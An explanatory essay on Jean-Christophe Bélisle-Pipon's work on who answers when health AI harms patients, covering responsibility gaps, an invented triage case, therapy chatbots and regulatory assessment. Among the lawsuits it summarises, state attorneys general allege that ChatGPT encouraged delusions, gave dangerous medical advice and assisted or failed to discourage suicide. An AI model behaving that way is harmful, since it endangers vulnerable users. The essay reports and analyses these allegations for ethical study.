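# Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon on responsibility and accountability in health AI governance

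## Bélisle-Pipon's work and the problem of answering for harm

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon is a bioethicist at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, Canada, where he is Assistant Professor in Health Ethics and directs the alethics lab research group. He studies the ethics and governance of health AI, meaning artificial intelligence used in clinical care, health administration or public health. This includes general chatbots when people ask them medical questions. Much of his work bears on who has to answer when such a system contributes to a patient's harm. His views on this are spread across journal commentaries, literature reviews and short public essays, and he co-wrote most of the academic pieces.

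### Career and writings

Bélisle-Pipon earned a physics degree and worked at the drug company Pfizer for six years before he moved into bioethics and completed a doctorate in the field at the Université de Montréal in 2017, according to his Simon Fraser University profile, *Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon*. He was interested in accountability before he worked on AI. As a doctoral student he took Québec's health ministry and the drug company GSK before the province's access to information commission, and in 2018 he won a decision on the transparency of vaccine purchasing agreements. From 2017 to 2020 he was a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School, where he worked on drug marketing and "the moral responsibility of regulators and industry", according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Jean-Christophe Belisle Pipon*.

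From 2022 to 2026 he led the ethics work of two research consortia in Bridge2AI, a US$130 million programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One of them, Bridge2AI-Voice, collects voice recordings and health data so that researchers can look for signs of disease in how people speak. His lab wrote the rules for collecting and sharing those data, and he chairs the committee that decides who may use them. He therefore does some governance work as well as writing about it. His funder, Health Research BC, emphasizes this in *Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon*, which describes him as working where "governance trails deployment" and embedding himself in research, clinical, industry and policy settings.

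His most frequent co-author on these questions is Vincent Couture of the nursing faculty at Université Laval, and Marie-Christine Roy usually writes with them. I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School joined them for one review. Vardit Ravitsky and Yael Bensoussan, colleagues from the voice project, wrote a 2023 commentary with him on synthetic data, listed on PhilArchive. The texts below matter most for responsibility; where only Bélisle-Pipon is named, he is the sole author.

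- Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, review the literature on why AI is hard to evaluate before a health system adopts it.
- Couture, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health*, gather the views of citizens and experts.
- Zoha Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (2023), explain how users come to overestimate mental health chatbots.
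- In a 2023 commentary in the American Journal of Bioethics, he and his co-authors discuss the ethics of ChatGPT in medicine.
- Bélisle-Pipon (2024), in *AI’s Quiet (R)evolution in Healthcare*, warns that people stop noticing AI once it is routine.
- Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024), in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, describe how powerful parties push ethical burdens onto users.
- Bélisle-Pipon (2024), in *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are indifferent to truth.
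- Bélisle-Pipon (2025), in *Prove AI Can’t Care First*, opposes making AI the default choice in hospitals.
- Couture, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, map the ethical literature up to November 2021.
- Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *When AI Rents Humans*, objects to treating clinicians as parts of a machine.
- Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *Fatal deception*, reads seven lawsuits against OpenAI as describing foreseeable results of chatbot design, though no court had ruled on the allegations when he wrote.

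The five solo pieces are the safest guide to his own views. Three are essays for the bioethics website Impact Ethics, and two are journal articles. The reviews are a weaker guide, because they are mostly summaries of other people's arguments, and Couture is the first author of two of the joint studies.

### Three words for answering

In their 2025 review, Couture, Bélisle-Pipon and their co-authors distinguish responsibility, accountability and liability, using definitions from a 2011 article for nurses by Marc Cornock. They define responsibility as holding someone responsible for an act, which is nearly circular. A more usable definition is that a person is responsible when an act or its outcome is rightly attributed to them. Accountability means being "called to account", or having to explain and justify one's conduct to somebody entitled to ask. Liability is legal accountability, where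 the person called to account may also be sanctioned or ordered to pay compensation.

Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people or institutions. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, the nurse is responsible for the error. The ward manager, who was at home that night, may still have to explain to the family how it happened, and a court may order the hospital to pay. This division is easy to understand because the nurse, the manager and the hospital each have a familiar relation to the mistake.

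Couture and colleagues remark, however, that the literature can use the words interchangeably, and they doubt that writers on health AI distinguish them. A separate review of 136 articles, *Scoping Review Shows the Dynamics and Complexities*, also found no clear definition of responsibility in this field and calls for more work on its moral, legal and causal types. The confusion matters in practice because an author who demands "clear responsibility" for AI errors might want someone to blame, someone to explain, or someone to pay, and a rule that provides one of these may not provide the others. An insurance fund, for instance, would compensate a family without explaining the error to them.

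Bélisle-Pipon uses the terms most precisely when he asks to whom people must answer. In his 2026 essay, he fears a future class of "care technicians" who answer to an algorithm for completed tasks and no longer to the patient.

### Why health AI strains these ideas

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. Health AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, build on these conditions and add that ignorance or lack of control excuses a person only when it is not their own fault.

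The first problem is a lack of knowledge. Many systems are "black boxes" whose users, and even programmers, can measure how often the output is right but cannot explain why the system produced it for a particular patient. Lang and colleagues give the example of a Google system for reading mammograms, reported in 2020. Its developers trained it on 91,000 images from women whose diagnoses they already knew, letting it adjust its internal weights until its outputs matched those diagnoses. They then compared its error rates on new images with those of radiologists. On average it did better than the American radiologists, but it missed a cancer that all six radiologists in one comparison had found. A doctor who knows the system's average accuracy still does not know whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

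Control is also weaker. Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors stressed in 2021 that some systems keep changing after release. In his 2024 article, Bélisle-Pipon notes that language models can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. He also argues that a printed warning to check the output is a poor safeguard. Most health professionals lack the time or expertise to check everything.

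Most of Bélisle-Pipon's own contribution concerns the workplace around the software. His 2024 essay points out that predictive systems already help to set triage priority, the order in which patients are seen, behind the scenes. He worries about "AI fatigue", a loss of critical attention to a technology that has become ordinary. His 2026 essay starts from RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI programs hire people for physical errands. He claims that hospitals have long handled clinicians in much the same way, through compressed appointments and standardised care pathways, and that this removes hesitation, the pause in which a clinician senses that something is wrong although the system reports nothing unusual. He ties this loss to responsibility, writing that "friction is where responsibility emerges".

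If that is right, a hospital can remove the moment in which a clinician would exercise judgement without removing the clinician's professional duty to exercise it. But the essay argues by analogy. It contains no figures on how often clinicians suppress a doubt for lack of time, and it does not specify how much friction is worth having. Delay also harms patients, especially in an emergency department.

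### A triage case

The following case is invented. A hospital with a crowded emergency department buys a tool that estimates, from a patient's vital signs and main complaint, how likely the patient is to deteriorate in the next few hours. A 61-year-old man arrives with pain between his shoulder blades, and the tool gives him a low-risk score. The clinician at the triage desk thinks he looks unwell and, without the tool, would have sent him for a scan at once. Instead she follows the score and sends him to the waiting room, where he dies three hours later of a torn aorta.

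The clinician had seen how the man looked and was worried. She also knew that, according to the hospital, the tool was more accurate than triage by staff alone, but she could not see which of his readings had lowered the score. Lang and colleagues discuss a radiologist in the same position, who defers to a more accurate system and misses a fatal tumour. In response to the charge that such a person defers too easily, they ask what anyone should have expected of him if he knew the system was better than he was and had no means of finding out why they disagreed. Bélisle-Pipon's remarks on friction suggest asking instead whether the clinician had the time and authority at the triage desk to act on her doubt.

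The developer chose the records the tool learned from, the outcome it predicts and the cut-off below which a patient counts as low-risk. It could have known that torn aortas were rare in its data and roughly how many low-risk patients deteriorate anyway, but not that this man would be one of them. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor argue that such design choices carry value judgements that users take on without seeing them. The cut-off, for example, sets how many missed emergencies are acceptable in exchange for a shorter queue.

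The hospital bought the tool, told staff to use it and decided how many people would work at the desk. It could have tested the tool on its own past patients before relying on it, but in this story it did not. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor write that institutions often approve a tool and then leave staff to supervise it without usage agreements or guidance on best practice. They call this "ethics dumping", a term from research ethics for the export of dubious studies to places with weak oversight. They concede that institutions must hand on some responsibility, and they judge the practice by whether the people who receive it also get the support to carry it. In his 2025 essay, Bélisle-Pipon adds that health systems often acquire new tools to justify savings, with little public attention to who decides which tasks suit AI.

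The regulator allowed the tool onto the market based on the developer's test results. It could have known that good results elsewhere do not guarantee the same in this hospital, and it could have required the developer to report failures. It knew nothing about how this department was staffed or how this patient looked.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this kind of problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Lang and colleagues reconstruct it, his argument has two premises. The first is that systems that learn and adjust themselves are very hard, and sometimes impossible, for people to predict and control. The second is that a person can be morally responsible for what such a system does only if it can be sufficiently predicted and controlled. It follows that no human being is properly responsible for some of the system's actions. A responsibility gap is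 a case in which harm occurs but no person or body seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible.

The triage death looks like such a case. The clinician controlled where the man went but could not know why the score was low, and the developer, who understood the tool better than anyone, had no control over the triage desk. But the hospital did not know how the tool performed on its own patients because it never checked. If a careful hospital would have checked, the rule about faulty ignorance means that not knowing is no excuse, and at least part of the gap closes. The gap would be pure only if the hospital had tested the tool, the results had been good, and the man had still died. Much of what people call a responsibility gap may be ordinary carelessness spread over several organisations.

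Some philosophers deny that even the pure version leaves a gap, and Lang and colleagues answer two of their arguments. The first is based on accepted standards: factories may ship batches with a tolerated share of defective goods, and medicine accepts drugs that harm a few patients. Similarly, they argue, if the tool was properly validated and had become the standard of care, following it was not wrong, and no one has to be to blame for the death. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes what is in dispute, that meeting the clinical standard is enough to make the practice morally permissible.

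The other argument, from Ezio Di Nucci, is that people who hand a decision to a machine stay responsible for it. In his view, clinicians who let software run a lottery for scarce resources are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that those clinicians had already decided to leave the matter to chance, whereas the radiologist in their own example was weighing his judgement against the system's output to decide what to do. The reply also works for the triage clinician, but less well for the hospital, which decided in advance to hand part of triage to a tool.

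Lang and colleagues include in the gap several duties that an opaque tool makes hard to fulfil: anticipating where its errors will fall, explaining its output, answering for harm afterwards and preventing a repetition. The dead man's family would soon ask why he scored low, and nobody at the hospital could explain it. A court might still find someone liable and award the family money, but this would not explain his score.

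### Distributed responsibility

One response is distributed responsibility, in which several people and organisations each answer for their own part in an outcome. In the triage case, the hospital would answer for skipping the test on its own patients, the developer for the cut-off, the regulator for the conditions it set or failed to set, and the clinician for putting her doubt aside. In his 2024 article on language models, Bélisle-Pipon uses the related phrase "shared responsibility" for developers, policymakers and healthcare institutions, but he does not work out how large each share should be.

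Lang and colleagues propose a more demanding arrangement, in which the parties voluntarily take responsibility even for what is not strictly their fault. Hospitals and clinicians would explain and answer for past harm, while developers would anticipate and correct errors. The justification is that all of these parties chose an opaque tool knowing that it would sometimes fail in ways nobody could explain. Lang and colleagues give the regulator none of these four duties, although it knew this too.

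Sharing responsibility makes things harder for the family, who now have four parties to question, each of which can truthfully point to a decision that another one made. The parties' individual shares of blame may also add up to less than the harm, since a death can follow from four small lapses or from none. The facts of the case don't settle whether the clinician should answer first because she was the last to decide, or the hospital because it arranged the conditions in which she decided.

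## Who should answer when health AI harms a patient

In 2023, Bélisle-Pipon and two co-authors asked who should take the blame if somebody died because of medical advice from ChatGPT. Their commentary in the American Journal of Bioethics replied to I. Glenn Cohen's article on what ChatGPT should mean for bioethics. Cohen had dealt carefully with privacy and bias, but Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors thought he had passed over responsibility and accountability, which kept coming up in the literature on medical AI they were reviewing at the time.

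They ask who should answer for harm to a patient but do not decide. They sort the candidates into individuals and systems. The individuals are the patient, the health professional and the developer. The systems are the hospitals and health systems that made ChatGPT part of their practice, and the corporations that built it.

They do argue that leaving the matter unclear is dangerous. If nobody knows who is accountable, people may become careless about how they develop and use the tool, and a harmed patient may find nobody clearly at fault and nobody able to put things right. They offer no evidence for the prediction about carelessness. It is more plausible for companies, which can weigh the cost of a safeguard against that of a lawsuit, than for doctors, who may well become more cautious if they aren't sure whether they will be blamed.

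### Tracing the fault

The co-authors think ChatGPT makes the question harder because it is a general tool. They compare it to a Swiss Army knife, which almost anyone can use for almost anything but which does no single job as well as a specialised tool. They contrast ChatGPT with Cohen's example of an algorithm that put white patients ahead of Black patients who were just as sick. Researchers found that the algorithm did this because it used the cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. ChatGPT has more than a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and an investigator has no comparable single input to look for.

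It is also less clear what a company owes its users when its product is general-purpose. A company that builds software for hospitals knows that patients will depend on it and can design it to meet medical privacy rules from the start. The maker of ChatGPT offers the same product to people who want a recipe and people who want a diagnosis, and the co-authors point out that these two groups need very different levels of transparency.

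Researchers located the fault in the cost algorithm, however, and de Kok still finds little accountability in what followed. According to de Kok's *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, the algorithm, a product of the company Optum, overlooked more than half of the Black patients with complex conditions whom it should have identified for preventive care. Optum's first response focused on improving future models, and the public debate largely ignored the patients who had missed out. The source is a blog post arguing for a new term, and its account of Optum's response comes from a newspaper report. Still, the case suggests that tracing a fault makes accountability possible but does not ensure it, because someone must also have the standing to demand an answer.

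### The clinician as the default

Much of the literature holds the clinician responsible by default. The evidence for this in Bélisle-Pipon's own work comes from the 2025 scoping review, a kind of review that maps what has been written on a subject without testing it. Couture and colleagues looked for the ethical issues that AI and big data raise for the health of whole populations. They searched Medline and Web of Science in June 2020 and November 2021, and narrowed 5,173 records to 243 articles in English or French. Two reviewers screened each record. The team then coded the articles by theme, starting from an existing map of AI principles and revising it as they read.

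Couture and colleagues report that the main tendency is to leave health professionals "in charge" when they use medical AI. The reasoning is that there is always a human in the loop between the system's output and the patient, so a human is responsible for what goes wrong. Afterwards one can ask whether that professional's decision to use the system was reasonable. The team are summarising other people's arguments here. Their support for calling this the main tendency is thin, because they cite one article for the claim and two for the reasoning, and do not count how many of the 243 agree.

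Couture and colleagues also collected cases that fit the default badly. A care robot may look after people with dementia, who are not fully competent to direct it. A social network may offer health-related services without being regarded as a health provider. When a device malfunctions, the candidates for liability in the literature include the manufacturer, the purchaser, the shareholders and even the AI itself. They add a table of recommendations with separate tasks for developers, professionals, policymakers and patients. For instance, developers should use representative data, and professionals should learn the limits of the tools. Almost all of these tasks come before any harm, and the table does not assign anyone to answer for it afterwards.

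They last searched the literature a year before ChatGPT appeared, a gap they acknowledge. Newer reviews suggest that opinion has moved towards shared responsibility. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), on radiology and oncology, reports strong convergence on dividing responsibility among several parties according to their roles, and notes that some writers want to reconsider laws that place all accountability on clinicians. In *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026) sorted 187 studies from 2020 to 2025 by their main ethical topic. About 16 per cent were chiefly about responsibility and accountability, roughly half the share for transparency. They found accountability fragmented, with significant gaps in the responsibility organisations take on. Because they chose the studies by scoring keywords in titles and abstracts, their percentages show how much attention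 each topic receives, not how far writers agree on it.

People who work with these systems are divided over who is responsible. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), researchers in the UK spoke to clinicians, administrators and AI developers. Most thought clinicians should be ultimately responsible for what happens to patients, but many disagreed about how much responsibility the AI's makers or the healthcare organisation shared. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, wondered "how much of that blame falls on the developers". In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026), developers and health professionals mostly held that no single party could be responsible. Patients expected the health system or their own clinician to judge whether an algorithm was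 safe, but most cared more about who would help them if a prediction was wrong.

The default assumes that the clinician can catch the AI's mistakes. That was easier to believe in 2023, when Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors could assume that general AI did not excel at specialised work. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

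MAI-DxO is built for diagnosis, so the result does not show that someone typing symptoms into a chatbot would do as well. But it coordinates general-purpose language models, so the Swiss Army knife comparison looks dated. On the hard cases, a physician who overruled the system would usually have been wrong. A rule that blames physicians for following bad recommendations also gives them a reason to overrule good ones.

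Lang and colleagues discuss a common remedy, which is to call in a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the AI. They doubt it will last as AI systems improve, because the second doctor may share the biases that misled the first.

### Clinicians as sensors and actuators

Bélisle-Pipon doubts the default for a different reason. In his February 2026 essay *When AI Rents Humans*, he describes how the marketplace RentAHuman breaks a goal into small tasks, defines each one in advance, checks afterwards that the person did it, and pays a fixed rate. He finds the same logic in hospitals' time-and-motion studies and in relative value units, the points used to price each medical service. He argues that hospitals treat clinicians as "sensors and actuators" who take readings from the patient for a larger system and then carry out what it requires. Unlike RentAHuman, hospitals deny assigning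 people this role. He expects AI to become a kind of middle manager that hands out small tasks and monitors compliance, and he thinks this is more likely than what people usually fear, that AI will replace clinicians.

If Bélisle-Pipon is right, the human in the loop may be unable to change what the system does. He doesn't conclude that this makes her less to blame. He claims that responsibility emerges from friction, the pause in which a clinician hesitates, which could mean either that hurried clinicians stop feeling responsible or that they stop being responsible.

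His own discussion counts against the idea that the feeling disappears. He says that these working conditions cause moral injury, the psychological wound of having to act against one's own ethical standards. A person can suffer it only if she still judges that she is doing wrong. But she has lost the power to act on that judgement, which excuses her from blame if the loss is not her own fault. A nurse who misses a symptom because the schedule allows eight minutes per patient has a stronger excuse than one who could have called a colleague over and didn't. Both are still accountable, since the family may ask what each of them saw.

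Clearing a nurse of blame doesn't settle who should answer instead. Bélisle-Pipon writes of systems and of "governance by optimization", but he doesn't name a person or office that should take over. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (2026), which concerns AI advice that patients bring into a consultation, proposes that accountability should depend on control and role. On this view, clinicians should not answer for the internal logic or failures of a model that they did not develop, deploy, control or audit. Under the same principle, the managers who set the eight-minute schedule would answer for it.

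They would reply, often correctly, that they had too few staff and too little money. In his 2025 essay *Prove AI Can't Care First*, Bélisle-Pipon describes Canadian health systems under great pressure to modernise, with staff shortages, an ageing population and politicians who have not made reforms. The chain of control can therefore run from the ward to the ministry. At each step up, decisions become more general and less closely linked to a particular patient's death.

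That essay starts from a 2025 memo in which Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told staff they must show that AI could not do a job before asking to hire a person for it. Bélisle-Pipon imagines a hospital with the same policy. He does not object to AI that processes claims or flags anomalies in scans, but he argues that much of what nurses and support workers do, such as calming an anxious patient or noticing a slight change in mood, depends on tacit knowledge that an efficiency test will miss.

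The policy would also change who could answer for harm, although he doesn't discuss this. A hospital that followed it would decide for each post whether to have a human in the loop. If a patient were harmed where the hospital had chosen not to employ a nurse, the hospital would have no nurse to blame and could be asked to defend its written decision that a machine could do the job.

### Advice without a clinician

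Many people already take advice from a chatbot with no professional present. In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Zoha Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon use therapy apps to examine this situation. They invent a patient, Jane, who has lost her job and lives far from her therapist. At the therapist's suggestion, she pays $10 a month for a chatbot that talks to her daily and reports on her mood. When Jane mentions suicide, the chatbot suggests exercises and hotlines and alerts the therapist, who phones her.

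The alert works only if a therapist is there to receive it. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon ask what this requires of the therapist, since a chatbot that runs day and night could keep her on call at all hours, which might harm her health and the care she gives. For apps with no therapist attached, they ask whether the developer or the organisation that markets the app should be accountable. They don't choose between the two, but they go further than the ChatGPT commentary, published the same year, by calling for regulation that determines how the duty of care is distributed.

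The evidence on marketing is a reason to look first at the company. The company behind Woebot, one of five products Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon examined, stated on its website that the US Food and Drug Administration had not evaluated the product and that it should not replace clinical care. The company also advertised a "therapeutic bond" and pointed out that traditional care is not always available when people need it. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon argue that such claims lead users to expect a therapist's care from a product that cannot give it. Therapists' confidentiality rules often do not apply either, because the US health privacy law HIPAA covers healthcare organisations and their business partners, and many companies that make wellness apps are neither. A company that sells an app this way gains some of the trust people place in therapists without taking on a therapist's duties.

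Prosecutors have since made a similar complaint about ChatGPT itself. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy.

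The attorneys general have chosen to hold the corporation responsible, one of the candidates in the 2023 commentary. Their claim about how OpenAI presented the product partly avoids the problem of tracing a fault through a billion parameters, because a court can examine what a company knew and what it told the public without finding out why the model produced a particular sentence. Showing that the sentence caused a particular death is harder. Bélisle-Pipon's reading of seven other suits against OpenAI fits this approach, because the company cannot easily plead ignorance if the harms were foreseeable results of the chatbot's design.

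### Answering without being to blame

A patient can die even when the company was honest, the hospital tested the tool, and the clinician was careful. If accountability requires fault, no one is accountable for that death. Lang and colleagues propose a voluntary arrangement, which they call "shared responsibilization", in which clinicians and hospitals would still explain and answer for harm, while developers would anticipate and correct errors.

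The argument for it has two parts. The first, which Lang and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, is that a person can take on responsibility by saying so. Someone who says "it was my fault" may be reporting a fact, but can also be settling who will answer when nobody knows whose fault it was. The second part is why anyone should say this. Normally, people do nothing wrong by doing only what duty requires. But the philosopher Shlomo Cohen describes situations in which they must either do something especially praiseworthy or do something wrong, though not blameworthy. Lang and colleagues think choosing an opaque tool puts its makers and users in this position. They don't think the choice was a mistake, since doctors who refuse the tool stay exposed to human error and bias, and there is some culpable ignorance either way.

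They illustrate this with a radiologist who trusted an AI system and missed a cancer. He would tell the patient that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry to have failed. The hospital might help cover the family's losses, and the developer would use the error to improve the system. They answer the objection that apologies invite lawsuits by arguing that a more accurate tool should mean fewer errors and less liability overall, though this would do little to help an individual radiologist who apologises and is sued.

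A larger difficulty is that someone who promises to answer for a harm may be unable to explain it. Lang and colleagues cite a New York hospital that in 2012 sent home a 12-year-old boy who soon died of sepsis. The hospital responded with a new discharge policy and extra checklists, which they think it owed to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. Had an opaque AI system been responsible, nobody might have known which change would have saved him. In his apology, the radiologist likewise explains why he trusted the machine, but not why the machine was wrong. The apology does give the patient somebody to talk to and ask for help, which is what most patients in the 2026 interviews wanted.

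The proposal is also voluntary, and by its own argument a company that declined would be blameless, so it does little about the laxity that worried Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors. It fits the ChatGPT case worst, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no hospital or clinician to take on the duties of explaining and answering for harm. If the company doesn't take on all four duties, nobody will take on the rest. Lang and colleagues confine their proposal to medical practice and leave open whether it would work elsewhere.

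Bélisle-Pipon's own answer is less developed. In his 2024 article on language models, he calls for shared responsibility. He asks developers to build transparent systems with interfaces that highlight their limitations, medical professionals to assess the output critically, and policymakers and healthcare institutions to help uphold ethical standards. He doesn't say who should answer if a patient is still harmed. The same year, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor criticised AI ethics guidelines for being vague. They argued that few people would dispute a principle such as accountability, but that without practical detail the burden falls on users. What he asks of policymakers and institutions is open to the same criticism. In the article on language models, he also wants experts to validate the models' output before clinical use, even though he admits that most professionals lack the time or expertise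 to check everything.

Bélisle-Pipon objects to making users check the facts without giving them the resources to do it. One could infer that whoever passes on the job of checking stays responsible for unchecked errors unless they also pass on the means to check. He doesn't state this rule himself, but under it a hospital that tells staff to verify every output and leaves them no time would answer for the errors they miss. A company that tells a frightened person at home to "check important info" would answer too, since that person has usually turned to the chatbot because they had no better way of finding out. A doctor who had the time, the training and the patient's records, and still copied out a wrong dose, would have to answer for it herself.

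## Assessing and overseeing health AI before and after approval

A hospital can equip its staff to check an AI tool only if the developer made the tool checkable. Who can answer for harm later therefore depends partly on choices that developers, regulators and purchasers make before the tool is used on patients. Bélisle-Pipon wants developers to start from the values of the people a tool will affect, and regulators and health systems to keep evaluating the tool after they approve it. He also wants bioethicists to continue the debate about the tool once its use has become routine.

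### Designing for values

At the design stage, he favours value-sensitive design, which identifies the values of affected people and builds them into a technology. In *Individuals and (Synthetic) Data Points* (2023), Bélisle-Pipon, Ravitsky and Bensoussan propose it as a way to foster ethical deliberation. Their commentary is a reply to Cho and Martinez-Martin's critique of how data sourcing for AI influences health care.

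Value-sensitive design dates from the 1990s, when some researchers objected that engineers thought mainly about function and efficiency. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* describes three kinds of work that designers repeat as a product develops. In the conceptual part, they name the values at stake and list the people affected, including those who never use the product. In the empirical part, they use interviews, surveys and similar methods to learn about the setting where people will use it. In the technical part, they examine how the technology's properties help or hinder those values.

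For the invented triage tool, the conceptual work would list the waiting patient alongside the clinician. The empirical work might involve asking nurses and former patients how many missed emergencies they would accept for a shorter queue. The technical work would determine whether each hospital can change the cut-off for "low risk" or must use the one the developer chose.

People will give different answers, and the method has no rule for choosing between them. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon took up this problem in 2024 in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*. They screened 2,568 studies, kept 115 and found 44 conflicts between values. The most common, in 16 papers, was between accuracy and transparency. For example, a developer can require a scan-reading system to produce a "saliency map", which marks the parts of the image that contributed to its judgement. Some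 writers fear that this constraint will make the system less accurate.

Most of the paper reports what others have proposed. One proposal is to add an ethical theory that ranks the values, but this will not persuade anyone who rejects the theory. Another is to ask the people affected, though what they value may not be what they ought to value. The proposal that matters most for accountability is to avoid the conflict. If a hospital wants transparency only so that somebody will be accountable, it may be able to achieve accountability through procedures and keep the more accurate opaque system. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon add that this fails when people want transparency for another reason, such as a patient's dignity in understanding a system that affects him. It would fail for the dead man's family, since a guaranteed meeting with the department head would not explain his score.

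Few developers of health AI seem to use value sensitive design, or at least few publish about it. Long, Novak and Walsh (2025), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, found 819 articles, of which nine qualified for full review. Most of the nine focused on individual or professional values, such as trust and autonomy. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers are unsure where to start and have no systematic way of deciding who counts as a stakeholder. A company could therefore claim to have followed the method after interviewing a few sympathetic doctors, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

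### Four neglected values

In the 2023 commentary on ChatGPT, Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors asked who should take the blame for a death and also named four values they thought the literature had neglected: causability, certifiability, contestability, and the compatibility of machine and human judgement. They give each value only a clause, so a developer would have to work out what it requires in practice.

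Causability concerns whether a system explains the reasoning behind its results. Computer scientists use the word for the quality of an explanation, much as they use "usability" for the quality of a product in use. The triage tool's developer would have to show the clinician which readings lowered the man's score. The developer should also test beforehand whether clinicians who see such explanations catch more of the tool's mistakes, because an explanation can reassure people without helping them.

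A system is certifiable if people can verify its algorithm and its outputs. The developer would need to number every version, keep the old ones, and let an independent tester run the tool on records that were not used to train it. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the tester would have to ask it the same question many times and certify an error rate.

Contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision, depends more on the hospital than on the developer. Someone at the triage desk must have the authority to change a patient's place in the queue within minutes. The patient can challenge a score only if he knows he has one. The burden of proof also matters. According to the 2021 review by Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, a person who disagrees with an AI recommendation must justify the disagreement with much more data than the system used. A hospital that took contestability seriously would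 let a clinician move a patient up the queue because the patient looked unwell.

Compatibility, the commentary's requirement that AI align with human logic and reasoning, is the hardest of the four to defend, because a system may outperform doctors precisely by using patterns that they don't. It seems more reasonable to require only that the tool warn the clinician whenever its score differs sharply from that of an ordinary triage scale, so that she knows to look again.

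### Approval and purchase

Once the product exists, two kinds of public body may examine it. A regulator, such as Health Canada or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), mainly judges safety, efficacy and quality, and decides whether a company may sell the product. A health technology assessment (HTA) body, which usually works for a province, region or state, assesses the product's clinical, economic, social and ethical effects and advises whether a health system should adopt it or pay for it. For the triage tool, the regulator would ask whether it predicts deterioration well enough to be safe, and the HTA body would ask whether the shorter queue is worth the price and the missed emergencies.

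In their 2021 review, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues examined what makes AI exceptional for health technology assessment (HTA). They searched five databases in December 2020 for articles from the previous five years and found 366. They selected 29 and added 17 by following up leads from those, for a total of 46, of which 28 discussed what sets AI apart. Two of the review's six authors worked at INESSS, Québec's HTA body, so the team knew the process from the inside but also had a stake in HTA being seen as important.

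They sort the reasons given in the literature into five dimensions:

- the nature of the technology, which is hard to define and may keep changing
- its effects on a whole health system, including people who are not ill
- inflated expectations, among them the belief that a result is better because it comes from a machine
- new ethical, legal and social problems, such as who is liable for harm
- new difficulties for evaluators, since performance differs more between the test and the real world than it does for drugs and devices

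These dimensions classify what other people wrote and don't measure how often the problems occur. Two examples in the review show why one-time approval may not be enough.

### The tool that goes out of date

A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, whereas an adaptive one changes as it processes new data. At the time of the review, the FDA had mostly approved locked products, which are easier to evaluate because they don't change after testing. But medical knowledge and patients do change, and Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues report the view that a locked tool may start to become outdated as soon as its developer locks it.

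Suppose, for example, that a locked triage tool catches 90% of emergencies among patients under 75 but only 70% among older patients, who were rare in its training records. If 100 of the department's 1,000 emergencies a year are older patients, the tool misses 120. Then a large care home opens nearby, and the number of older patients rises to 400 of the 1,000. The tool now misses 180, so 60 more people a year wait when they should be in treatment, even though the software hasn't changed and the regulator's test results are still correct.

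An update might fix this, but the hospital would probably have to pay for it. The review warns that poorer organisations may put off updates and keep using an outdated tool, which could eventually amount to malpractice. Withdrawing an algorithm can also be harder than clearing a drug from the shelves, because the algorithm may be embedded deep in the hospital's computer systems, where few people know it is running.

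Adaptive algorithms avoid some of these problems but have others. They can change without their users knowing, so evaluators have to keep checking that they are still safe, and they are more vulnerable to cyberattacks. An evaluation of either type soon goes out of date. The review also reports that regulators and users should always know which type they are dealing with.

### The tool that learns from inflated bills

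In the second example, doctors at some hospitals have often adjusted their billing to use the codes that pay best. A developer trains an algorithm on those administrative records, which list an expensive procedure for patients with a certain complaint, although many of them received a cheaper one. The algorithm treats the expensive procedure as normal practice and recommends it at another hospital, where doctors may never have billed this way. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues call this kind of imported habit "tropism" and expect it to lead to a series of recommendations that are not cost-effective.

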